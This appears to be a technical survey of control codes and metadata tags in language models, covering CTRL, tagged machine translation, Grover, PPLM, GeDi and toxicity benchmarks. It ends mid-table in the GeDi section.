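# Control codes and metadata tags in language models, from CTRL to date, place and attribute conditioning

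## What a tag does to a language model

A tag is a token or short string attached to a text, usually at its start, that states a property of the text, such as its source, date, country, topic or quality. If a language model is trained on tagged text, a user can put a tag before a prompt, and the model will tend to continue the prompt in the style and with the content typical of texts with that tag. For example, the name of an encyclopedia makes encyclopedic prose more likely. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019) called its tags control codes, and some later work kept the name. Tags often state metadata, which is information about a document that is not part of its body. Researchers use tags to steer what a model writes and to make training more efficient, since a model given the source of each page may need fewer pages to reach the same skill.

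### Tokens, training and loss

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A token is a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The model generates text by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the end of the text and repeating the process with the longer text. The prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue.

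Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training, and it uses general text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that follows, using data that developers choose for a purpose, such as conversations. In both stages an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the training loss. The loss at one position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51 and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0.

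Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. A model with lower perplexity predicts text better, but this does not guarantee better answers. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained two models of the same size, one on 160 billion tokens with web addresses as tags and the other on 240 billion tokens without tags. The model with tags had a perplexity of 13.3 and the one without had 12.9, yet both averaged 56.7 out of 100 over ten tests of knowledge and reasoning.

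### The same objective with one more condition

Let x be a text of n tokens. The chain rule of probability splits its probability into a product, in which the upright bar means "given":

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is one next-token prediction, so a model that predicts next tokens well also assigns good probabilities to whole texts. The loss for the text is −log p(x), the sum of the losses at its positions. Now let c be a tag. The tagged objective has the same shape:

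p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

The only difference from an ordinary model is that every factor is also conditioned on the tag c. The effect is most visible at the first token, where the ordinary model has no context.

The network and the training algorithm need not change when tags are added. Keskar and colleagues used a standard Transformer, the design behind most current language models, in which the prediction at each position can draw on all earlier positions. Every prediction in a text can therefore draw on a tag placed at the front. The developer adds the tag to each text before training begins, and the vocabulary grows by a few entries at most. An exception is the model in *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has a separate component for the control signal that the text stream can draw on but cannot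 alter. Pretraining on documents together with their metadata is usually called metadata conditioning, and putting a tag before the prompt when the model is in use is called conditional inference.

### Why the tag changes the prediction

Pretraining data come from very unlike sources. Gao and colleagues give the example of web pages about Tim Cook, which range from biographies that call him the CEO of Apple to memes along the lines of "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Without tags, a model has to make one prediction that serves all of these pages at once. Castillo and colleagues write that prediction as a mixture. If f stands for the source of the text, then

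p(next | text) = Σ_f p(next | text, f) · p(f | text)

where the sum runs over all the possible sources. The first factor is the prediction that would be right if the text came from source f. The second is the probability of that source, given the text so far.

In a corpus that draws 20% of its text from source A and 80% from source B, a certain word might come next with probability 0.6 in A and 0.05 in B. Without any other evidence, an untagged model's best estimate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, which matches neither source. A model given the tag A can predict 0.6. When the text comes from A and the word appears, the loss is 1.83 for the untagged model and 0.51 for the tagged one.

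Text can supply the same evidence as a tag, but more slowly. Suppose the document's opening words are nine times as likely under A as under B, and that they leave the 0.6 and the 0.05 unchanged. By Bayes' rule, the weights become 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for A and 0.8 for B, so the probability of A rises from 0.2 to about 0.69, and the untagged prediction rises to about 0.43. A second phrase with equally strong evidence for A would raise the prediction to about 0.57. A long enough prompt therefore has most of the tag's effect, and a tag makes the largest difference when the prompt provides little of this evidence.

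This view of language models predates the work on web-address tags. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same kind of sum to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In their account, every document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography in which a nationality follows a name. Each example in the prompt shifts probability towards the concept that fits, until the others have very little left. Their proof assumes that the model matches the distribution of its training data exactly. Real networks only approximate it and need not compute the two factors separately, so the mixture is best treated as an idealisation.

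People hope to use tags for control because, without them, whoever writes the text can move the model from one source to another. If the opening words are nine times more likely under B than under A, the untagged prediction drops from 0.16 to about 0.065. Castillo and colleagues point out that a few sentences in the style of Reddit, the discussion site, may be enough to move a model between sources. When a model takes f as an input, the factor p(f | text) disappears from the prediction, so the ideal tagged model stays at 0.6.

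The loss gives some indication of whether a real model will come to depend on the tag in this way. Castillo and colleagues compare the lowest average loss possible for a model that ignores the signal with the lowest possible for one that uses it. With C for the text so far, Y for the continuation and F for the signal, these minimum losses are the entropies H(Y | C) and H(Y | C, F). The gap between them is the conditional mutual information, I(Y; F | C), which measures how much the signal reveals about the continuation that the text so far does not. In the two-source example, with no opening words and counting only whether the word comes next, the minimum losses are 0.44 and 0.29. A model can get below 0.44 only if its predictions depend on the tag. But where the text already reveals its source, the gap is close to zero, so training puts little pressure on the model to use the tag. In ordinary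 training data the tag and the text nearly always agree, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to follow the tag when the two conflict.

Training with tags also has a drawback if the tag is missing when the model is used. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues apply the same decomposition to this case. The model must then estimate p(f | text) from the prompt alone, and they argue that training with tags makes it worse at this. In their experiments on artificial text from known grammars, tags lowered the average loss only when they were also present at use. When they were missing, the loss was about the same as for a model trained without tags.

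### Design choices

The method leaves a developer several things to decide, and the published models differ on nearly all of them.

A tag can be a new special token or plain text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for good text and one for bad. Gao and colleagues use plain text, writing the label "URL", a colon and the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. A special token takes up only one position, but it starts without any meaning. This isn't a problem in pretraining, where every token starts that way, but it is in fine-tuning. When Korbak and colleagues added their tokens to an already pretrained model, its quality fell noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, even though they had set the new tokens' starting values close to the average of the old ones. Plain text takes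 up more positions, but users can write tags that never occurred in training because the model already has the tokens to spell them.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) combines the two forms by putting a plain-text tag between special opening and closing tokens. A control model trained with only the opening and closing tokens learned at almost the same pace as an ordinary model and reached the same average test score, so the reported effects come from the tag's content and not from the extra positions.

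Most tags come before the text. Some come after it, and the logarithm of the joint probability makes clear what each position does:

log p(c, x) = log p(c) + log p(x | c), with the tag before the text

log p(x, c) = log p(x) + log p(c | x), with the tag after the text

With the tag in front, log p(x | c) is the tagged objective, and log p(c) only trains the model to reproduce how common each tag is. Developers can drop log p(c) by loss masking, which keeps the tag's tokens in the input but leaves them out of the loss. With the tag at the end, the model can't use it to predict the text, because it works from left to right. The tag can then contribute only through log p(c | x), which trains the model to infer the property from the text, so masking it would leave it with no effect. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tried both positions, masking the tags in front and keeping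 those at the end in the loss. Some tags at the end also sped up learning, though less than the best tags in front. Tags at the end give no direct way to steer the model's output, because the model never sees them before the text.

Even when the tag comes before the text, not everyone masks it throughout training. Gao and colleagues mask it from the start because training on the tag's tokens slightly lowered test scores in preliminary runs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Step 3.5 Flash*, began masking partway through training. Their model has 196 billion parameters, and each of its pretraining texts follows a readable string that gives the content type, language, domain and source. The loss covered both the string and the text for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then only the text. They hypothesize that the model had by then learned to use the string, so the rest of the training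 could go entirely into predicting the text.

Korbak and colleagues keep the tag tokens in the training objective throughout, so their model can generate tags in the middle of a text. In their tests on offensive language, they had to set the probability of both tag tokens to zero during generation.

Tags also differ in how much text each one covers. Many systems label a whole document and, if it is too long for one training sequence, repeat the tag on each part. Keskar and colleagues split their data into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the domain's control code at the start of each. Korbak and colleagues label each sentence, or each line for program code, and report that this worked substantially better than one label per document. This is probably because the properties they cared about are local. A long and mostly civil discussion can contain a single insult, and a label for the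 whole document would be wrong about either the insult or the rest.

Some labels come with the text, and others have to be made. Web addresses need no labelling and exist for most web data, but a classifier has to assign labels for quality and offensiveness. Korbak and colleagues score each sentence automatically and mark it as good or bad according to which side of a threshold the score falls on. The quality scores in *Beyond URLs* come from a small model trained on 410,000 web samples, each of which a larger language model had scored from 0 to 5 for educational value. For topics, the same paper compares labels from two 24-category classifiers, one for subject and one for format, with free-form descriptions written by a language model. Made labels can express almost any property, but the classifier's mistakes carry over into the tags.

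A model trained only on tagged text does worse on untagged text, so developers usually leave tags off some of the training data. Korbak and colleagues omit the tag from 1% of sentences at random. Fan and colleagues mix in 10% untagged text throughout training, so they can test the model without tags at any point. Gao and colleagues instead save the untagged text for the cooldown, the last stretch of pretraining.

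## From translation tags to CTRL, 2016 to 2019

### Tags in machine translation

Machine translation researchers were tagging text three years before CTRL, at first to supply information missing from the source sentence. German has an informal word for "you" (du) and a polite one (Sie), while English has only one, so a system translating "Are you kidding?" has to pick a form of address without information about who is talking to whom. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, let the user choose by adding a token for informal or polite address to the end of the English sentence.

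A translation network can use a tag from the first word of its output, wherever the tag appears in the source sentence. Its encoder reads the whole source sentence, and its decoder draws on the encoder's output as it writes the translation word by word. In an ordinary language model, a tag at the end of a text comes too late to influence that text.

The training data were 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. Sennrich and colleagues wrote rules that marked a German sentence as informal if it had an informal pronoun or an imperative verb, and as polite if it had a polite pronoun. The rules found 0.48 million polite pairs and 1.09 million informal ones, and the rest counted as neutral. The researchers tagged only half of the polite and informal sentences, choosing them afresh in each pass through the data, so that the system would still work without a tag. They also gave half of the neutral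 sentences a random tag, to discourage the system from adding a pronoun just because a tag was present.

The main test used 2,000 sentences with a form of "you" in the English. Without a tag, 351 translations were polite and 1,471 informal. With the polite tag, 1,728 were polite and 64 informal, and with the informal tag, 1,831 were informal and 28 polite. The rest had no form of address, according to the same rules that had labelled the training data. The choice of tag also affected BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BLEU rose from 20.7 without a tag to 23.9 when the tag matched the human translation of each sentence, and fell to 17.9 when every sentence had the polite tag. In a second, random sample of 2,000 sentences, most of which needed no form of address, 1,385 translations were neutral without a tag and 1,386 with the polite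 tag, so the random tags had worked as intended.

The model did not always follow the tag. It translated "You foolish boy" with the informal pronoun even under the polite tag. Sennrich and colleagues explain that neither "foolish" nor "boy" is likely in polite speech, and they call their tags soft constraints for this reason. *One Source, Two Targets* (2021) repeated the set-up on the same data and also found that most translations had the requested form.

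*Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation* (Kobus, Crego and Senellart, 2016) used tags for subject area, because a word like "administer" needs different French translations in medicine and in politics. The paper trained English–French systems on 4.3 million sentence pairs from six domains: IT, literature, medicine, news, parliamentary debates and tourism. Putting a single domain token at the end of the source sentence had mixed results. Compared with an untagged system trained on the same data, it gained 0.64 BLEU on news and lost 0.40 on parliamentary debates. Tagging every word, by appending a few numbers that represent the domain to each word's input vector, worked better. This version beat the untagged system in all six domains, by between 0.26 and 0.92 points. In one example, the tagged system described a patient's doctor carrying out an injection, which the untagged system had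 translated as being "on the agenda" of the doctor.

These gains are small, probably because the domain is mostly clear from the English sentence. Wrong tags had a much larger effect. IT texts scored 10 to 14 points lower with the tags of the other five domains, though news scored only 0.81 points lower with the tag for parliamentary text, which is similar. Since users may not know the right tag, Kobus and colleagues also had a classifier choose one for each sentence. It was right for 83% to 98% of sentences, depending on the domain, and the translations were still better than the untagged system's in all six domains. They were also 0.3 points better on transcripts of TED talks, a domain that was not in the training data.

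Tags for the target language added the ability to request language combinations that never occurred in training. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, put a token for the target language at the start of each source sentence and left the network itself unchanged. The source language needs no tag because it is evident from the words. One network covering twelve language pairs scored on average 5.6% lower than twelve separate networks of the same size. With about two and a half times as many parameters, the gap narrowed to 2.5%.

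They then trained a network on only Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, and tested it on Portuguese to Spanish. It scored 21.6 BLEU, or 24.8 when the training data also included the two reverse directions. Translating in two steps through English scored 30.9. For Spanish to Japanese, which are unrelated languages, direct translation scored 9.1 and translation through English 18.0. The tag therefore worked for untrained pairs, but the translations were considerably worse than those made through English. Adding a fairly small amount of direct Portuguese–Spanish data raised the Portuguese to Spanish score to 31.8, slightly above that of a network trained on this pair alone.

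Johnson and colleagues also tried mixing tags. The network turns each token into a vector of numbers, so they could feed it a weighted average of the tokens for Japanese and Korean. The output usually flipped from one language to the other when the weights were about equal, but sometimes it switched in the middle of a sentence. They suggest that the decoder pays less attention to the token at the start as the translation gets longer, and that the words already written then determine the language. If so, a tag at the front affects later words partly by shaping the first ones.

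### Several attributes at once

In translation, the source sentence determines most of the content, but Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, used a model to write sentences of film reviews from the values of six attributes alone. The model was a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the text from each word to the next. It received a vector of all six values with every word, rather than a tag at the front, so it did not have to retain the attributes from the start of the sentence.

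The training data were 2.8 million sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Two of the attributes came from the site's metadata and four from simple rules applied to the text.

| Attribute | Source of the label | Result when requested |
|---|---|---|
| Personal voice | "I" or "my" in the sentence | 100% personal; 99.85% impersonal |
| Descriptive style | At least 35% adjectives | 85.7% descriptive; 96% non-descriptive |
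| Theme (plot, acting, production, effects, other) | Word lists | 91.7% to 99.9% on the theme |
| Length | Word count | 0.2% to 2.6% outside the range by more than two words |
| Professional style | Reviewer's status on the site | Judges picked the professional sentence in 72.1% of pairs |
| Sentiment | Reviewer's score for the film | Judges picked the positive sentence in 86.3% of positive–negative pairs |

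The near-perfect results are for attributes that a rule can detect from the words, and Ficler and Goldberg used the same rule to check the output. Results were lower for attributes that people had to judge, where guessing would score 50%. The labels may partly explain this, because a reviewer's score applies to the whole review, so a sentence of praise in a hostile review counts as negative. Ficler and Goldberg also tested only the sentences to which the model gave the highest probability, which may have inflated the rates. They chose 3,285 in total, from 1,000 for each combination of values.

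Perplexity, a second measure, was 24.4 for a model without attributes and 23.3 for one with them. When Ficler and Goldberg supplied a false value for personal voice, it rose to 27.5, but a false value for sentiment raised it only to 24.3. The model evidently relied much less on sentiment than on personal voice.

To test an unseen combination, they removed all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, retrained the model and asked it for sentences of that kind. Every sentence it generated had a personal pronoun, and 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for the model trained on all the data. The loss is smaller than in translation between language pairs not seen in training, perhaps because a pronoun and a plot word can appear in the same sentence without affecting each other much.

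Controlling style could also make the content less accurate. *Controlling Personality-Based Stylistic Variation with Neural Natural Language Generators* (2018) describes a model with one token per personality, trained on 88,000 artificial utterances about restaurants. The output was coherent and varied in style as intended, but it had more errors of meaning. The results suggested that, even with a large training set, a network can benefit from more explicit information about style than a single label provides.

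### Grover and the fields of a news article

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) moved from single sentences to whole articles in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They built Grover to study how well a machine could write disinformation and how to detect it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. They trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites, mostly published between late 2016 and March 2019.

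Grover divides an article into five fields: the site's domain name, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. Each field has its own start and end token. To generate a body, the user supplies any of the other fields in a fixed order, then the body's start token, and the model writes until it produces the end token. The same procedure can generate a headline for a finished body, or a plausible author.

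Grover has to handle any selection of fields. In training, Zellers and colleagues randomly split each article's fields into two groups and had the model predict one group and then the other. They kept the fixed order within each group, so the model had to learn at most 2⁵ = 32 arrangements of the five fields, instead of the 5! = 120 possible with free ordering. They also dropped each field with a probability of 10%, and everything except the body with a probability of 35%, so that Grover could write without metadata.

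On articles from April 2019, a month after the training data ended, the metadata lowered the perplexity of the body by 0.6 to 0.9, and the largest model reached 8.7. The test compared using all the fields with using none, so it doesn't separate the effect of the date or the domain from that of the headline, which often reveals much of the story.

Raters found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover rewrote it, scoring it 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19 for the human originals. This could have been because Grover ignored the fields and wrote ordinary news, so Zellers and colleagues also asked raters how consistent each article's body was with its headline. Grover's articles scored 2.64 out of 3 and the human ones 2.85, so the headline did influence Grover's text, though the match was slightly weaker than in human writing.

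### CTRL's data and codes

Grover generates only news, but Keskar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce applied tags to a broad mixture of text. Their model, CTRL, has 1.63 billion parameters and was the largest publicly released language model when it came out in September 2019. Its 140 gigabytes of training text included Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news, parliamentary and UN translations, question-answer pairs, posts from 45 Reddit forums, and OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

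Each source has a domain code. There are over 50 codes in all, according to Salesforce's announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*. Most are everyday words. Wikipedia, Books and Reviews are self-explanatory. Links stands for OpenWebText, and the Reddit forums have codes such as Horror (r/nosleep, a forum for scary stories), Legal (r/legaladvice) and Diet (r/keto).

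Other, finer codes appear inside the text. Keskar and colleagues treated the data as one long stream of tokens and inserted these codes where they applied, often at the start of a document. A review has "Rating:" and a number from 1.0 to 5.0, a Reddit post has "Title:" and "Text:", and a page from OpenWebText starts with its web address. The researchers then cut the stream into training sequences and put the domain code at the front of each. Every prediction in training was therefore conditioned on the domain code, but on a finer code only if that code appeared earlier in the same sequence. A sequence from the middle of a long web page, for example, would begin with Links but lack the page's address.

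CTRL was also trained only on tagged text, unlike the politeness system and Grover. In the instructions for the released model, Keskar and colleagues warn that the output may be nonsense if the first token is not a valid code, and they recommend the Links code to users who have no preference.

CTRL's developers deliberately took its codes from structure already in the data. Sennrich and colleagues had needed grammatical rules to label their sentences, and Ficler and Goldberg had needed word lists. Such labels are limited to properties that someone can write a rule for. A document's source is known without labelling, so the developers could keep the large and varied data that a general model needs. A web address often also gives the section, the date and a few words of the headline. Source codes also let users generate text in the style of a particular community without knowing how to imitate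 it in a prompt.

A code of this kind stands for everything the texts in its source have in common. Horror produces the first-person narration of r/nosleep as well as frightening content, and Legal produces the format of a Reddit post. CTRL has no code for third-person horror stories or for politeness because no source in the data consisted only of text with either feature.

*Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) makes a related criticism. Building a dataset with the desired features and training a model on it from scratch takes a lot of effort, and the resulting large model is restricted to the codes in that dataset. Fine-tuning takes less effort but has the same limitation. The paper instead leaves the language model unchanged and steers it with a separate topic model that takes little compute. CTRL's users could still add some codes of their own, since Keskar and colleagues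 released fine-tuning code in the same month as the model. They could also prompt CTRL with new web addresses.

### The sample texts

The CTRL paper's only evidence of control is 23 sample texts. Keskar and colleagues report no success rate for any code, no reader ratings and no comparison with an untagged model of the same size. This is weaker evidence than in the earlier politeness and film-review papers, which both counted how often the output matched the request. The samples show that a code can have the intended effect, but Keskar and colleagues left it to others to measure how often it does, including those who later tested CTRL for toxic text.

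Several samples share a prompt and differ only in the domain code. After "A knife", the Reviews code produces "is a tool and this one does the job well", with a rating of 4.0, while Horror produces a scene with a scream and a spider. Relationships continues "My neighbor is" with "a jerk and I don't know what to do", while Legal continues it with a threat to sue over the use of a pool. These prompts are an easy test for a tag because they are only two or three words long and would fit almost any source.

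Using a source's control code does not make the output as accurate as the source. With the Wikipedia code, CTRL continues the prompt "Anarchism is" with a definition in an encyclopedic tone, followed by the claim that Pierre-Joseph Proudhon coined the term in *The Poverty of Philosophy*, dated 1844. But Karl Marx wrote that book in 1847, as an attack on Proudhon.

More specific codes can follow the domain code, and the model can then generate text without a prompt. The domain code "Reviews" followed by a rating of 5.0 produces praise for a hair product, while a rating of 1.0 produces a complaint about a flimsy case and a screen protector that does not fit. In both samples, the model then writes a second review with the same rating.

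CTRL's most flexible codes are web addresses, because users can make up new ones. Keskar and colleagues wrote three addresses in the format of CNN's website, each with the words "us president meets british pm" and the date 20 September, but in different years. CTRL wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair for 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron for 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May for 2018. The addresses contained none of these names, so the model must have used the year to choose them.

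The date was only a rough guide, however. Blair had left office in June 2007, and the prime minister that September was Gordon Brown. The model probably made this mistake because Bush and Blair were in office together for more than six years, so the training data would have had far more articles about their meetings than about Bush's meetings with Brown. The headline for 2018 has Trump and May meeting for the first time, but they had already met in January 2017. These addresses also combine the date with a site and a headline, whereas later work on T5, a language model from Google, used the date as a separate prefix.

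Other made-up addresses vary the site or the section. When the address contains the words "star spotted", the model writes about astronomy if the site is CNN and about the actress Winona Ryder if it is Entertainment Tonight. An interview with George Clooney covers his acting career if the address contains "style" and the Trump administration if it contains "politics".

A few codes make the model perform a task. Given the code Questions, then "Q:" and a question, the model writes an answer after "A:". Given the code Translation, then an English sentence and the word "French", it writes a French version. These codes work as templates because they reproduce the layout of the training data, and they constrain the output more than any others. After the answer or translation, the model continues with more examples of the same kind.

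Tasks with one right answer also led Keskar and colleagues to change how the model picks its words. Asked for the capital of Australia, CTRL gives Canberra the highest probability, but it also gives some to Melbourne, Sydney and other cities, so random sampling will sometimes give a wrong answer. Always taking the top token avoids this but tends to produce loops. They therefore divide the score of each previously generated token by about 1.2, then take the top token. A score of 6 becomes 5, so that token ranks below any unused token with a score above 5. A given code and prompt then always produce the same text, but this consistency does not make the text more likely to fit the code.

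Two samples combine codes in ways absent from the training data. In one, the code Diet comes before an English sentence about losing 10 kilograms and the label "German". CTRL translates the sentence, then writes more pairs of English and German lines on the same subject. With the code Translation, successive pairs are unrelated, because the translation data consisted of shuffled single lines. The Diet code thus contributed the coherence of a forum post as well as the topic. In the other sample, the code Politics comes before a French title, and CTRL continues with a French post about American immigration policy, although Keskar and colleagues found no such post in the training data. These are two chosen samples, whereas Johnson and colleagues and Ficler and Goldberg had measured how much worse their models performed on unseen combinations.

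### Source attribution

CTRL can also work in reverse, ranking the domain codes by how well they fit a given text. The model supplies p(x | c), and Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of the code given the text:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) · p(c) / Σ p(x | c′) · p(c′)

where the sum runs over all the domain codes c′. The factor p(c) is the prior, the probability of each code before anyone looks at the text. Keskar and colleagues found that using each domain's share of the training data as the prior gave too much weight to the large domains. If one domain had 100 times as much text as r/keto, a sentence would have to be more than 100 times as likely under Diet before Diet came out ahead. They therefore gave every code the same prior. The prior then cancels out, and the ranking depends only on p(x | c), so the code with the lowest perplexity comes first.

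In the instructions for the released model, Keskar and colleagues list the perplexity of "I lost 10 lbs! Feeling great!" as 28.96 under Diet, 29.22 under Weight (the forum r/loseit) and 36.16 under Fitness. If the sentence is eight tokens long, p(x | c) is the perplexity raised to the power −8. With only these three codes, the probabilities would be about 48% for Diet, 44% for Weight and 8% for Fitness. Over 80 tokens, the same perplexities would give about 67% for Diet, 33% for Weight and almost nothing for Fitness, because small differences add up over a longer text.

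The method ranks control codes by how well each predicts the text. It does not trace the text to any document, so even a sentence that resembles nothing in the training data gets a ranking. Salesforce describes the method as identifying the data sources most likely to have influenced the model, which is a stronger claim than the calculation supports. A high rank also does not mean that a forum's members agree with a statement. For "I love God", the best code is Christianity and the second best is Atheism, presumably because people often discuss God in both forums. Keskar and colleagues warn against reading the ranking as a measure of truth.

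Adding a full stop can also change the ranking. For "Global warming is a lie" without one, the top three sources are r/eli5 (a forum for simple explanations), r/science and r/unpopularopinion. With the full stop, they are r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Salesforce explains that the version with the full stop is a complete statement, while the other may be the beginning of a longer sentence. In the formula, the full stop multiplies p(x | c) by the probability that the sentence ends there. If that probability were 0.5 in one forum and 0.1 in another, the full stop would shift the odds between them fivefold. For "Global warming is a real phenomenon", r/eli5 again comes first without the full stop and drops out of the top three with it. CTRL's data from that forum are posts asking for an explanation, in which a statement like this is more likely to continue into a question.

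## First tests of whether tags hold, 2019 to 2022

The samples in the CTRL paper could not show how often a control code works. From late 2019, researchers began to measure this, and much of this work focused on offensive text. Offensive output was an obstacle to releasing a model, and researchers could score it at scale with Perspective API, a free classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw had built for online comments. It gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely people are to find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

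### RealToxicityPrompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a test that much later work adopted. They scored sentences from OpenWebText for toxicity and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, because a random sample would have contained very few toxic ones. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, with an average length of about 12 tokens. Scored on their own, about 22,000 prompts were toxic (a score of at least 0.5) and 77,000 were not.

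The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

Both metrics describe the worst of 25 continuations, so they look more alarming than the rate for a single one. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, had a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts. If all these prompts carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation would produce this figure, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, drew one continuation per prompt from the same model and found that about 4.2% were toxic.

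CTRL with its Links code for web text did no better than GPT-2 at avoiding toxic text. Its toxicity probability was 50% on non-toxic prompts and 85% on toxic ones. With the Wikipedia code, the figures were 44% and 82%. Without a prompt, CTRL with the Wikipedia code produced clearly less toxic text than any other model in the test, but a prompt of half a sentence from the web was enough to cancel most of that effect. In CTRL's training data, the code had almost always matched the text.

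Gehman and colleagues also added a toxic and a non-toxic token to GPT-2's vocabulary, put the matching one before each of about 150,000 random OpenWebText documents, and continued pretraining the model on them. In the test, they put the non-toxic token before every prompt. The table gives the toxicity probability for this and other methods.

| Method applied to GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
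|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Toxicity tags | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| List of banned words | 27% | 43% | 81% |
| Raising the probability of non-toxic words | 31% | 39% | 80% |
| Further training on clean text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | 5% | 17% | 49% |

The tags worked about as well as a list of banned words. One likely reason is that only 2.1% of OpenWebText documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity. If Gehman and colleagues used this threshold for the tags, about 3,000 of the 150,000 documents were tagged toxic, and those tagged non-toxic were almost the same as web text in general, so the tag carried very little information. The clean-text method used only the least toxic 2% of documents, so its better result partly reflects the choice of data. The tags also covered whole documents, which Korbak and colleagues later found less effective than tagging each sentence.

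The result for PPLM, a method that changes how the model generates text, looks better than it should. PPLM is slow, so Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt, and drawing fewer lowers the chance of getting a toxic one. On the same assumption of equal risk, plain GPT-2 would have scored 23% with 10 continuations per non-toxic prompt, not far above PPLM's 17%.

None of the methods was reliable. For 327 prompts, every model produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of about 0.9 or higher. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic, but others were harmless and ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

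### PPLM and the gradient of a classifier

PPLM came out three months after CTRL. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, wanted to control an existing model without training it again for each attribute. They started from Bayes' rule, with a for the wanted attribute:

p(x | a) ∝ p(a | x) · p(x)

An ordinary language model supplies p(x), and a small attribute classifier supplies p(a | x). The classifier can be a list of topic words or a single layer with about 1,000 parameters per attribute.

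A classifier judges text that already exists, whereas a language model has to choose the next token. PPLM connects the two through the model's memory of the text. For every earlier token, a Transformer stores vectors called keys and values, and its later predictions depend on the earlier text only through them. PPLM repeats three steps for each new token:

1. The language model makes its ordinary prediction, and the classifier estimates the probability that the text has the attribute.
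2. The algorithm computes the gradient of this estimate, which is the direction of change in the stored vectors that raises it fastest. It moves the vectors a small step in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times.
3. The language model predicts the next token again from the altered vectors, and the program draws a token from the new prediction.

These steps alone soon produce unnatural text that the classifier still scores highly. PPLM therefore adds a penalty for moving far from the original prediction and samples each token from a weighted average of the original and altered predictions.

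Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with CTRL on short openings such as "The potato". Human judges found 56% of PPLM's texts and 50% of CTRL's to be on the requested topic. For sentiment, CTRL scored 77% and PPLM 70%. CTRL's codes worked fairly well when the prompt was short and neutral. PPLM's results depended partly on writing several texts and keeping the one its classifier scored highest, which raised its sentiment accuracy from 40% to 74% in a separate comparison.

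The repeated gradient steps make PPLM very slow. Gehman and colleagues needed 14 seconds to generate a 20-token continuation with it, compared with 0.2 seconds with plain GPT-2.

### GeDi and the comparison of two codes

The next method, *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), came from a Salesforce team that included Keskar and McCann from CTRL. The team pointed out that a control code is less useful for specifying what a model should avoid. A code also carries over the style of its source, so a model with a code for positive film reviews tends to turn any prompt into a film review.

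GeDi fine-tunes a small language model with two opposite control codes, then uses it to guide a larger model that has no codes. Let c be the wanted code, c̄ the unwanted one, x the text so far and v a candidate for the next token. If the two codes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x, v) = p(x, v | c) / [p(x, v | c) + p(x, v | c̄)]

This is the calculation that Keskar and colleagues used for source attribution, but GeDi applies it to every candidate token before the model chooses one. The new probability of v is then

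p_new(v) ∝ p_large(v | x) · p(c | x, v)^ω

where a larger ω gives stronger steering. The following example uses invented numbers and ω = 2. The guide is trained on film reviews, and the text so far, "The evening was", is equally likely under both codes.

| Candidate | Large model | Guide, positive code | Guide, negative code | p(c \| x, v) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0324 |
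| dreadful | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| cinematic | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.00025 |

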